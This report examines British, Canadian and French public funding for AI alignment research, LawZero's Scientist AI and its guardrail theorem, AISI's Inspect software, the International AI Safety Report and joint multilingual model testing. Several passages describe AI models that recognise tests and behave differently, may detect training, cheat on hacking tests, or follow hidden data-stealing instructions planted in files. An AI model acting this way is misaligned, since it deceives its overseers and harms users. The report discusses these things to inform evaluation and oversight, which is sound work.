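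The sums were large for the field. The Alignment Project started with about US$20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of AI safety and Transformer's own main funder, spent about US$12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had already committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme.

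By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them:

- **Application to full proposal:** 101 of at least 800, or at most 12.6%
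- **Full proposal to grant:** 60 of 101, or 59%
- **Application to grant:** 60 of at least 800, or at most 7.5%

The winners were in only eight countries, according to a government announcement reposted by Granted AI.

AISI wrote on the fund's website that it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The average grant may be smaller, because AISI had earlier, in February, described the £27 million as funding "available", and the total may include computing credits and money for later grants. If it includes all £5 million of AWS credits, the average falls to about £367,000 in cash. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

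The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave applicants more help than most research councils do. Each shortlisted team spent four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed it, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. But AISI pays monthly in arrears, after a team reports on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A small non-profit may struggle to pay salaries while it waits for the money, though a large university can easily manage the delay.

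In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August it wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. One round can pay for a researcher and some experiments, but a professor can't build a permanent group on it. Stopping after one round also makes it harder for the fund to draw mathematicians and economists into alignment, since they need some assurance of further money before they change fields.

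### What the money pays for

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are using ideas from physics to make training more predictable. An ordinary training algorithm behaves like a ball rolling through a hilly landscape, where height represents the model's error. Friction eventually brings the ball to rest in a valley. Many valleys are about equally deep, and chance partly decides which one the ball stops in, so two models with equal scores may behave differently in situations that training never covered.

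The Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, removes the friction, so the ball never stops. Its equations of motion make it slow down where the error is low, and it spends most of its time there. Because its total energy stays constant, the researchers can calculate how likely it is to be in any region. They hope to use this to steer training towards better-aligned models, and will test the method at larger scale. They would still need a way to recognise which regions contain well-aligned models.

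Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design to AI. This branch of economics looks for rules that lead self-interested people to behave as the rule-maker wants. One of their topics is memory. A developer can erase an AI system's record of a conversation, which an employer can't do with a worker. An auditor could, for example, give a system the same request during a test and during real work, with nothing in its memory to distinguish the two. A system that would otherwise behave well only in tests would then have to behave well in both cases or risk exposure. The approach fails if the system can recognise a test from other clues, as some current models can.

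Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests would therefore take about three million tests with no failures.

Statisticians have methods for estimating the probability of rare events with fewer test runs, but AI evaluators seldom use them. One method, splitting, divides a rare event into more common steps. Suppose a disaster requires six steps in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. The overall probability is one in a million, but a tester can estimate it with about 6,000 runs by restarting 1,000 from each stage. This works only if the tester knows which steps lead to the disaster.

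### Canada's share

Jiang's project is one of four that Canada supports through the Alignment Project. Zhijing Jin in Toronto is using game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI agents work together. Linglong Kong in Edmonton is studying whether a small amount of corrective training can remove bad behaviour that appears after a model's release. Yonatan Kahn, also in Toronto, generates artificial particle-physics data whose true structure he knows, so he can check whether a model has learned that structure or only imitates the data.

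Canada pays each of its teams C$165,000 for one year, about a fifth of the fund's average of £450,000 per project, although the teams also get computing and expert support. The Canadian grant is worth about £92,000 at the rate the Government of Canada (2025) used to convert the fund's £1 million maximum to C$1.8 million.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute pledged C$1 million to the project in July 2025, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, and CIFAR appears to have announced the same C$1 million again in February 2026. The four grants cost C$660,000 in their first year, and the remaining C$340,000 would extend only two of them for a second year unless CIFAR adds money.

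The grants are part of the research programme that CIFAR runs for the institute. The programme includes short exploratory studies, called Catalyst Projects, and larger teams, called Solution Networks, that build practical tools. CIFAR defines safety broadly, and Brooks places the four alignment projects alongside other work, including a network on fake evidence in court cases and another on how AI serves speakers of different languages. Both are worthwhile subjects for a Canadian government, but they have little bearing on how OpenAI trains a model. CIFAR can fund research relevant to that training through the Alignment Project, with British staff helping to assess it.

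### LawZero and Scientist AI

Canada's largest alignment effort, LawZero, is outside the CIFAR programme. Bengio founded the Montréal non-profit, which started in June 2025 with US$30 million from donors. By August it had raised more than US$35 million, including a grant from the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). It then won one of the Alignment Project's 60 grants.

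In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September the two governments promised the non-profit up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The money would pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada (Soltys, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026). The maximum is six times what Canada gave its own safety institute in 2024.

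LawZero is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that would predict events without trying to influence them. Bengio and his colleagues think current training methods can create hidden goals. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which reflects human aims such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which can teach it to please or manipulate them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, described a different way to train and use a model:

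1. **Label the data.** Software converts each text into a statement about who said what. A web page claiming that a drug is harmless becomes "this page claimed that the drug is harmless". The system treats only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as established facts.
2. **Train a Predictor.** A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all the data. To explain why a page made its claim, it must consider whether the drug really is harmless, as well as whether the author had a reason to lie.
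3. **Spell out the reasoning.** A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language. The Predictor assigns a probability to each one, so people can inspect the argument.
4. **Check before release.** A guardrail asks the Predictor how much an answer or action would raise the risk of a specified harm, and blocks it if the increase is too large.

The Predictor never receives a reward for the effects of its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. It can forecast that a warning will cause a bank run, but training can't reward it for causing or preventing one. *AI Safety (2026)*, which sets Scientist AI within a wider safety system, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and separate software would compare them with limits people had set. The whole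 system would still need independent verification.

The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For a harm *H*, it withholds an answer when:

log-odds of *H* if released − log-odds of *H* if withheld ≥ α

The designers choose the limit α. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the difference is about 0.69. A limit of 0.5 would block the answer, even though the harm would remain unlikely. The designers must still define the harm, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining it perfectly could amount to solving alignment.

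A dishonest Predictor could defeat the guardrail by underestimating harm, so the paper's main theorem limits how likely training is to produce one. It groups possible Predictors into bands with similar training error, and shows that at any point in training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones up to 1,000 times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

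The proof is only a few lines long because most of the argument is in the claim that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 mistakes would be 0.01^10,000, or one in 10^20,000.

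They do not assume independence, which would be a poor assumption because one network makes all 10,000 judgements with the same parameters. If it has learned to overlook a certain kind of emotional pressure, it could make every mistake for the same reason. *R* is also very hard to measure. An untrained network almost never predicts well, so researchers can't randomly sample enough accurate ones to count how many are dangerous. They could disprove the claim by finding many dangerous Predictors in a band, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

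The theorem also has a narrow scope. It does not cover isolated mistakes, people who misuse an honest Predictor, or agents built on top of one, as LawZero acknowledged in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper specifies what the labelling software must do but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves the experiments to future work.

LawZero has published experiments on a related danger, described in its *Research*. Its staff disturbed the internal signals of open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters while the models read a passage, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models often answered perfectly. One of the disturbances imitated a technique that developers use in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and change its behaviour. The finding is useful for understanding existing models, but the experiments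 didn't test whether Scientist AI works.

The July 2026 safety paper is the clearest result so far from an organisation that the Alignment Project supports, but it is hard to attribute to the grant. Bengio and colleagues thank several charities as well as CIFAR and ARIA, which both back the Alignment Project, but they do not mention AISI or the project itself. Bengio had also proposed Scientist AI before the project existed.

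### France's formal methods and a Paris benchmark

France has put more public money into proving that AI software is reliable than into aligning frontier models. Its €73 million national AI research programme, which Inria runs with two other public research bodies, includes a project on formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to verify aircraft software. A verifier can take a range of possible sensor readings, calculate the range of values each part of a neural network could produce, and prove that the final output stays within safe limits.

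This works well for small networks with clear numerical limits. In large language models, the calculated ranges become too wide to be useful, and nobody has a numerical definition of a deceptive answer. The research could help Airbus certify a landing system long before it helps a frontier AI developer.

Non-profits in Paris work more directly on general-purpose models. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), founded in 2024, built a benchmark called BELLS to test the commercial filters that companies place around chatbots. Its researchers reported in 2025 that some specialised filters missed almost all harmful questions that were asked directly. Asking a general-purpose model whether a question was harmful worked much better. But these models sometimes answered questions they had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large, a French company's model, answered more than half of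 them. Research funded by a grant for general theory might not have found this fault. CeSIA relies largely on private donations, so the French state can take little credit for its work.

### Inspect, the software AISI gives away

Inspect, AISI's software for testing AI models, is its most practical contribution to outside research. AISI wrote it for its own evaluations and released it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use or change it for free. Before then, many laboratories wrote their own testing software, so a difference between two published scores could come from the software rather than the models.

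An evaluation in Inspect has four main parts. A hacking challenge like those AISI gave Mythos Preview shows how they fit together:

- **Task:** The complete test, which combines a set of problems with the instructions for running and marking them. Each problem has an input ("find the hidden text on this computer") and usually a target, here the text itself.
- **Solver:** The procedure by which the model attempts a problem. It can be a single question or a long loop in which the model types commands, reads the results and tries again inside a sealed-off computer.
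- **Scorer:** The rule for marking the attempt. Here it checks whether the model's answer contains the hidden text. For an essay, it could ask another model to apply a marking scheme.
- **Log:** A record of every message, command, setting and score, which people can read in a viewer.

Because the parts are separate, a researcher can change the solver while keeping the same problems and scorer, to find out whether better tools raise a model's score. Researchers can run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral by changing one setting. Readers can check the log for the kind of cheating that AISI found in its hacking tests.

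METR moved to Inspect from its own software, and Apollo Research and Epoch AI also adopted it. These named users are better evidence of Inspect's use than download figures, which are inflated by automated systems that fetch the same package many times a day. No reliable count of users exists, because anyone can run Inspect without telling AISI. AISI worked with Canada's Vector Institute and the British non-profit Arcadia Impact to build a public library of more than a hundred ready-made tests. The library includes tests from published papers, so other researchers can repeat an experiment without writing it again.

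The best evidence that frontier developers use Inspect comes from Anthropic. In October 2025 it released Petri, a tool built on Inspect that searches for misbehaviour by having one model hold long conversations with another. In Inspect's terms, the model that asks the questions is the solver, and a third model that judges the conversation is the scorer. Petri's code is public, so outsiders can confirm that it uses Inspect.

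### Money from the companies under test

OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or 21%. AISI runs the fund and also tests OpenAI's models, so it may have to criticise one of the fund's donors. OpenAI could respond to a damaging report by declining to give again. Academics who hope for future grants or model access might also avoid projects that would embarrass a donor, and outsiders would not see that they had done so.

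Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to companies. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Bengio advises the fund, and LawZero receives money from it. When AISI announced the grants, it did not say whether he had stayed out of the decision on LawZero.

OpenAI said its money did not influence the selection process and paid for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The dates support this, since AISI published its call for proposals in July 2025 and planned to finish the full applications by October, while OpenAI's contribution became public only in February 2026. The contribution was enough for about twelve extra projects at £450,000 each. A company has much less control when it gives to a shared fund with separate reviewers than when it gives a grant directly to a professor. But donors could still put pressure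 on AISI in a later round, even though OpenAI showed restraint early on. AISI could offer better protection by publishing its rules on conflicts of interest and asking donors to commit for several years.

The companies' role is larger in the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026 to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million of the headline £300 million, and two companies account for the rest. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

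Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of that £200 million is cash. A credit probably costs the company less than its face value, and the lab can spend it only on that company's products. Scientists who build their methods around Claude or GPT may find it hard to switch later. The lab could also lose access for reasons outside the companies' control, as foreign users of two Anthropic models did when the US government cut them off in the summer.

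The government's safeguards are that the lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and will also work with Google DeepMind and a British company, Basecamp Research. The government has not yet published details of the committee. The conflict of interest is milder than at AISI because the lab will defend against disease, not decide whether OpenAI's models are safe. But both bodies are part of the same government's AI policy, and ministers who need £200 million of credits for the lab may find it harder to back AISI in a dispute with the same companies.

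Public money can create pressure as well. LawZero became a non-profit partly to be "insulated from market and government pressures", but two governments are now by far its largest known backers. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has argued that the country needs its own infrastructure for safety research, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. That goal fits LawZero's plans for now, but a government that wants Canadian products could push the organisation to build one before the safety research is ready.

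### What frontier developers have adopted

Frontier developers have adopted publicly funded testing tools. Anthropic uses Inspect, and in 2025 xAI reported results from AgentHarm, a set of 110 harmful tasks for AI agents that AISI helped to create with Gray Swan. Anthropic could have written its own framework and xAI could have chosen another test, so the public work probably saved them time more than it changed their plans. It did change how they measured their models, which outsiders can verify from the companies' publications.

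No frontier developer appears to have announced that it uses a technique from an Alignment Project grant to train or control a model. The projects have been running for less than a year, and several are theoretical, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that they will fail.

Public research can also get too much credit. In August 2025, AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI showed that removing dangerous biology texts from a model's training data made it much harder to restore the missing knowledge later. Days earlier, OpenAI had released two open models and disclosed that it had filtered their training data in a similar way. The public study gave other developers better evidence for a method OpenAI was already using.

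Companies quickly adopt publicly funded ideas that improve performance. In 2014 Bengio's laboratory in Montréal, with support from CIFAR and other Canadian public funders, introduced attention, a way for a network to focus on the most relevant parts of a text. Almost every large language model now uses a version of it. Attention made models better at the work companies wanted to sell, whereas a safety method may add cost or make a product refuse more requests.

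LawZero first wants to build a guardrail that a company can attach to an existing model, because training a frontier model from scratch in the way Bengio proposes would require a company to abandon much of what it already does. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to work with companies including Cohere. A trial at Cohere would show whether the guardrail works in a commercial product. To persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to adopt it, LawZero would need to show that it catches dangerous actions that their own monitors miss, at a cost and speed they would accept.

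## How the three countries help produce shared scientific evidence

Britain, Canada and France also work with other governments on evidence that all of them can use, mainly through two institutions. The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, how it could cause harm and how to reduce the risks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links ten government bodies that compare ways of testing models. Neither has power over developers, so their influence depends on what governments and companies do with their work.

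### Who writes the Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The EU, the OECD, the UN and the 30 countries invited to the summit can each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, according to the member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Panel members advise Bengio and promote the findings at home but do not write the text.

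Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, set out how they produced the latest edition:

1. **Drafting.** Bengio, two lead writers and a team of about 30 researchers write the chapters.
2. **Early review.** Outside specialists comment on the first drafts.
3. **Wider review.** The panel, a group of senior scientists, companies and civil society organisations comment on a combined draft.
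4. **Final decisions.** The writers choose which comments to accept, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the result.

Governments comment on the Report through their nominees but cannot veto any sentence in it. The UK government took some of its principles for the Report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but did not adopt the IPCC's practice of having member governments approve the summary of each report line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a process closer to the IPCC's for a separate UN panel, with an advisory council that could amend the text by a two-thirds vote. Governments might feel more committed to a text they had approved, but they could also remove findings they disliked.

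The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreements among experts, such as whether people could lose control of AI. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A minister can see from this that the question is open, but not which view each country's nominee took.

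All three countries supply people to work on the Report. Nine of the fourteen members of the 2026 secretariat came from AISI and five from Mila in Montréal. One of the two lead writers, Carina Prunkl, works at France's Inria. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the Report had a permanent international home, and a year later it was still doing so. AISI's role in the secretariat creates a possible conflict of interest because AISI also funds Bengio's laboratory, LawZero. The outside reviewers reduce the risk that either would shape the text to suit the other.

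The 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries, including China. The US government, which has the most direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had no nominee, although an American official had sat on the panel for the interim edition. American scientists still helped write the Report, and all four companies reviewed it.

### What each edition concluded

| Date | Edition | Main conclusions |
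|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance and how likely the worst outcomes are. No known method gives strong assurance that a model is safe. |
| January 2025 | First full edition | Abilities are growing quickly. Methods of reducing risk are improving, but all have serious limits. |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | Models can reason step by step and work alone for longer, which makes biological risks, cyberattacks and human oversight harder to manage. |
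| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Developers have better ways to train and monitor models, but often don't know how well these prevent harm. |
| February 2026 | Second full edition | Models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Most risk management is still voluntary. |

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) introduced the Key Updates because AI was changing too fast for a yearly publication. For example, the second full edition, published in February, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed AISI's simulated attack on a company, an estimated 20 hours' work for an expert, so a minister who relied on the February figure would have been badly prepared for April.

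The 2026 edition also covers less than its predecessor. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the new UN panel's work. AISI narrowed its remit in a similar way, but in the report's case the UN panel had been given the omitted subjects.

### Who has used it

The Report's clearest link to a law is in California. In June 2025 a group of experts convened by the state's governor cited the first full edition in its advice on frontier AI, and legislators drew on that advice for Senate Bill 53. Two of the group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also worked on the 2026 edition. The Report contributed evidence but probably did not cause the law, because a California senator had proposed a stricter bill in February 2024, before the first edition appeared.

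The Report's influence in Europe is hard to isolate because Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Ideas that appear in both texts may have reached the code through him rather than through the Report.

Other uses of the Report are weaker evidence of its influence. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* presents the Report's findings to Australian readers without committing the government to anything. Frontier developers reviewed the drafts, but none appears to have credited the Report with a change in its safety policy.

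Critics complain that the Report summarises the evidence and leaves the decisions to others. The Report warns that governments face an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people unprotected. But it makes no policy recommendations, including on which of these risks to take.

The restriction lets countries that would not agree on a policy, such as China and Britain, both nominate experts to a summary of research. It also keeps Bengio's team from settling how much risk to accept, a political question that voters have not asked the team to decide. The team can still make that choice easier, and in 2026 it added specific scenarios and forecasts for how AI might develop.

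Even if the Report had made a recommendation, that would not have given governments the power to carry it out. In June 2026 policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the Report. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Participants wanted a coalition of middle powers for that reason. They drew their own conclusion from the Report's evidence, as governments were meant to do, but the meeting has so far produced no known change in policy.

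### The International Network

The second institution, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tests models instead of reviewing research. Ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In its *Mission Statement* (2024), the members promised to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions. The United States was the first chair.

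Members confirmed the current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year, and describes a narrower job. Members can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what a government should do about it.

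The network has published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in them and found no later joint tests.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Compare testing methods | Check safeguards across languages | Learn how to test AI agents |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
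| **Tasks** | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories of harm, plus hacking tests | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language, 119 hacking tasks |
| **Languages** | 14 in the multilingual test | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| **Who ran models** | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia; Britain for hacking | Singapore, France, South Korea; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |

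### When institutes get different answers

In the first test, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. The Singapore team measured 89.9%, the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%. When they compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answer. After the Singapore team corrected for these differences, its score rose to 96.2%. The Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) documents a government body changing its result because of work with others, though the test itself was not important for safety.

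The gap on reading comprehension was larger and had no such simple fix. Llama scored 73.3% in the British team's test, 77.5% in the Singapore team's and 82.7% in the American team's. The American team had spent longer improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering. A law that applied to models scoring above 80% would have covered Llama based on the American result but not the British one. Countries that want common rules based on test scores would first have to agree on how much effort testers should put into getting a model's best performance.

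In the second test, members checked whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. Singapore's institute ran the two models in ten languages. Another AI model and native speakers at the institutes then judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, and the safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the models into ignoring their instructions.

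The AI judge's verdicts differed from people's on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often approved answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. An institute that relied on an automated judge could therefore report that a safeguard worked when it had failed.

Vij and colleagues named Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but did not say which model got which score. This made it easier for institutes to discuss their methods without accusing a company, but it also meant that neither Mistral nor Google faced public pressure to fix the weaker model.

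### What Canada and France contributed

Canada handled Cantonese and Farsi in the second test. Its Cantonese team found that some requests written to test for harm were legal in Canada. One prompt was meant to ask for help infringing the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. Helping a Canadian user with this request would have been legal, but a tester following the original marking scheme would have failed the model for it.

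Canada's most useful finding came from the third test, in which agents used simulated tools to carry out tasks. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data. An agent passed if it refused the crime, ignored the hidden instruction or completed a legitimate task safely. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

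Both models passed more often in English than in Farsi overall, but one did 8 percentage points better in Farsi on tasks that could leak private data. The Canadian team examined the records and concluded that this model was less competent in Farsi, not safer, because it often tried to follow the harmful instruction but failed to operate the tools. A government that looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the model was safer in Farsi on these tasks. The team expected agents to become more dangerous in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

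The overall gaps between languages are less certain. The better model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. Each language had 156 tasks, so a difference of up to about 11 points could arise by chance if the two sets are treated as independent. The institutes also ran each model only once in each language, and some translated tools did not work.

France's team ran an additional model on its own computers and rewrote the AI judge's instructions to have it record whether the agent's tools had worked. Testers can use that record to distinguish an agent that refuses to commit fraud from one that tries and fails. France also contributed tasks, and in the second test it had supplied a hacking benchmark and judged the French answers.

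Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running a model in any of the joint tests. Canadian staff translated prompts, judged answers and analysed results. Kenya had a similar role, although Canada is far richer. The published accounts may omit some work, and Canada may have preferred this role. But a country that only analyses other countries' tests gets less practice at running its own, which it would have to do if OpenAI offered it an unreleased model. France, whose institute has no budget of its own, gained some of that practice by using the staff and computers of existing bodies.

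In the hacking part of the third test, Britain led work on how test conditions affect results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Running each task ten times instead of five did little to reduce uncertainty. An institute with a small budget could use these findings to save money, though stronger models may make better use of the extra tokens. The results need checking before use because Seah and colleagues found in their detailed analysis that higher randomness in the output harmed Model E's performance, but attributed the effect to Model F in their summary.

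### The guidance Britain promised

In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to use the network's July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating AI models. She told reporters that AISI's test of Mythos Preview had made other countries keen to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In February the network had published eight broad points of agreement, including that a test should have a clear purpose and that others should be able to repeat it.

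*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the NAAIMES network, gives practical advice to outside testers. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups: a handful for exploring the model's behaviour, 70–80% for improving the testers' instructions, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Otherwise, testers may adjust the instructions until the model does well on those particular questions and overstate its general ability.

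Dividing the questions makes the final score less precise. A test with 100 questions might leave 25 for the final score, and if the model answered about half of them correctly, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points either way. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and advises testers to consider the number of questions in each group. It also tells them to compare AI judges with human ones, keep full records and look for cheating. These steps address problems that members had met in their own tests.

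The guidance covers existing tests that software can mark automatically. It excludes AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, so it leaves out most of what made AISI's work on Mythos Preview valuable. It also gives no advice on interpreting results. A new institute could use it to run a reliable test of a model's biology knowledge, but would need other help to build a cyber range or decide whether a score was alarming. Members plan to work on agents next.

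Canada and France each published a paper on a question the network's members had left open, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises both. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued that testers should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. France's INESIA advised testers with little money to ask first what decision a test will inform and which result would change it, then start with a cheap version of the test. This advice suits most of the network's members, which have far smaller budgets than AISI.

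No government or developer appears to have announced that it changed its testing because of the guidance, which is only five months old. An institute could also adopt it without saying so. For now, the guidance is evidence that the members can agree on methods and finish a document on time.

### Whether the Network works without the United States

The United States chaired the network at its launch, hosted the first meeting and helped lead the first joint test. Adan and colleagues found that it made only a small contribution to the second test, in the analysis of hacking results. They found no American contribution to the third test, the largest so far, which the other nine members completed.

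The United States remained a member after the network changed its name, and its standards agency, NIST, published *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, which also sets out the points agreed in February. The July guidance builds heavily on an earlier NIST document, and in the third test the institutes used American software to run one of the two sets of hacking tasks. The other members therefore still depend on American technical work, although American officials do less of the joint testing.

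The network can develop methods without active American participation, because its members can practise on open models or on closed ones that anyone can pay to use. But it can't replace American cooperation when members need access to a model before its release, and membership gives them no right to that access. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI, Britain raised this directly with Washington, and the network appears to have played no part in restoring AISI's access.

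## How summits and declarations turn expertise into norms

AISI can show that a safeguard fails, and the International Network can agree on how to measure the failure, but neither decides what a developer should do about it. Governments try to decide that at summits, where they negotiate declarations. These are short public texts in which states, and sometimes companies, say what they will do. No court enforces a declaration, and a signatory that ignores it usually risks only embarrassment. Britain hosted the first AI summit and co-hosted the second, and France hosted the third. Canada and France have since each chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies.

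### What a host controls

The host of a summit picks the subject, the guests and the date, and its diplomats usually write the first draft of the text.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government restricted the agenda to frontier AI, although many campaigners wanted to discuss jobs and discrimination. It invited China over the objections of some Conservative politicians, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, 26 other countries and the EU. On the second day, the British met a smaller group that excluded China. This group backed government testing of models before release. American companies would probably not have discussed access to unreleased models in front of Chinese officials, so the British needed separate meetings to get both China's signature and support for testing.

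Writing the draft declaration gives the host an advantage because other delegations spend their limited time on amendments, and they can soften a sentence more easily than they can add a subject the host left out. The summit's date works as a deadline because ministers and executives like to arrive with something to announce.

A summit host can't make other governments sign its declaration, and it has more to lose than they do if they refuse. A summit that ends without a declaration looks like a diplomatic failure, so a reluctant delegation can demand weaker wording as the last day approaches.

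### How one promise spread from Seoul

The clearest case of a summit changing what companies did began with a proposal from outside government. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that each developer decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for the developer's existing safeguards, and what to do when a model reached them. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind that month. In October, days before the Bletchley summit, British officials recommended the practice in a guide for developers and asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. OpenAI published a framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so on 17 May 2024.

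Four days later, Britain and South Korea opened the second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

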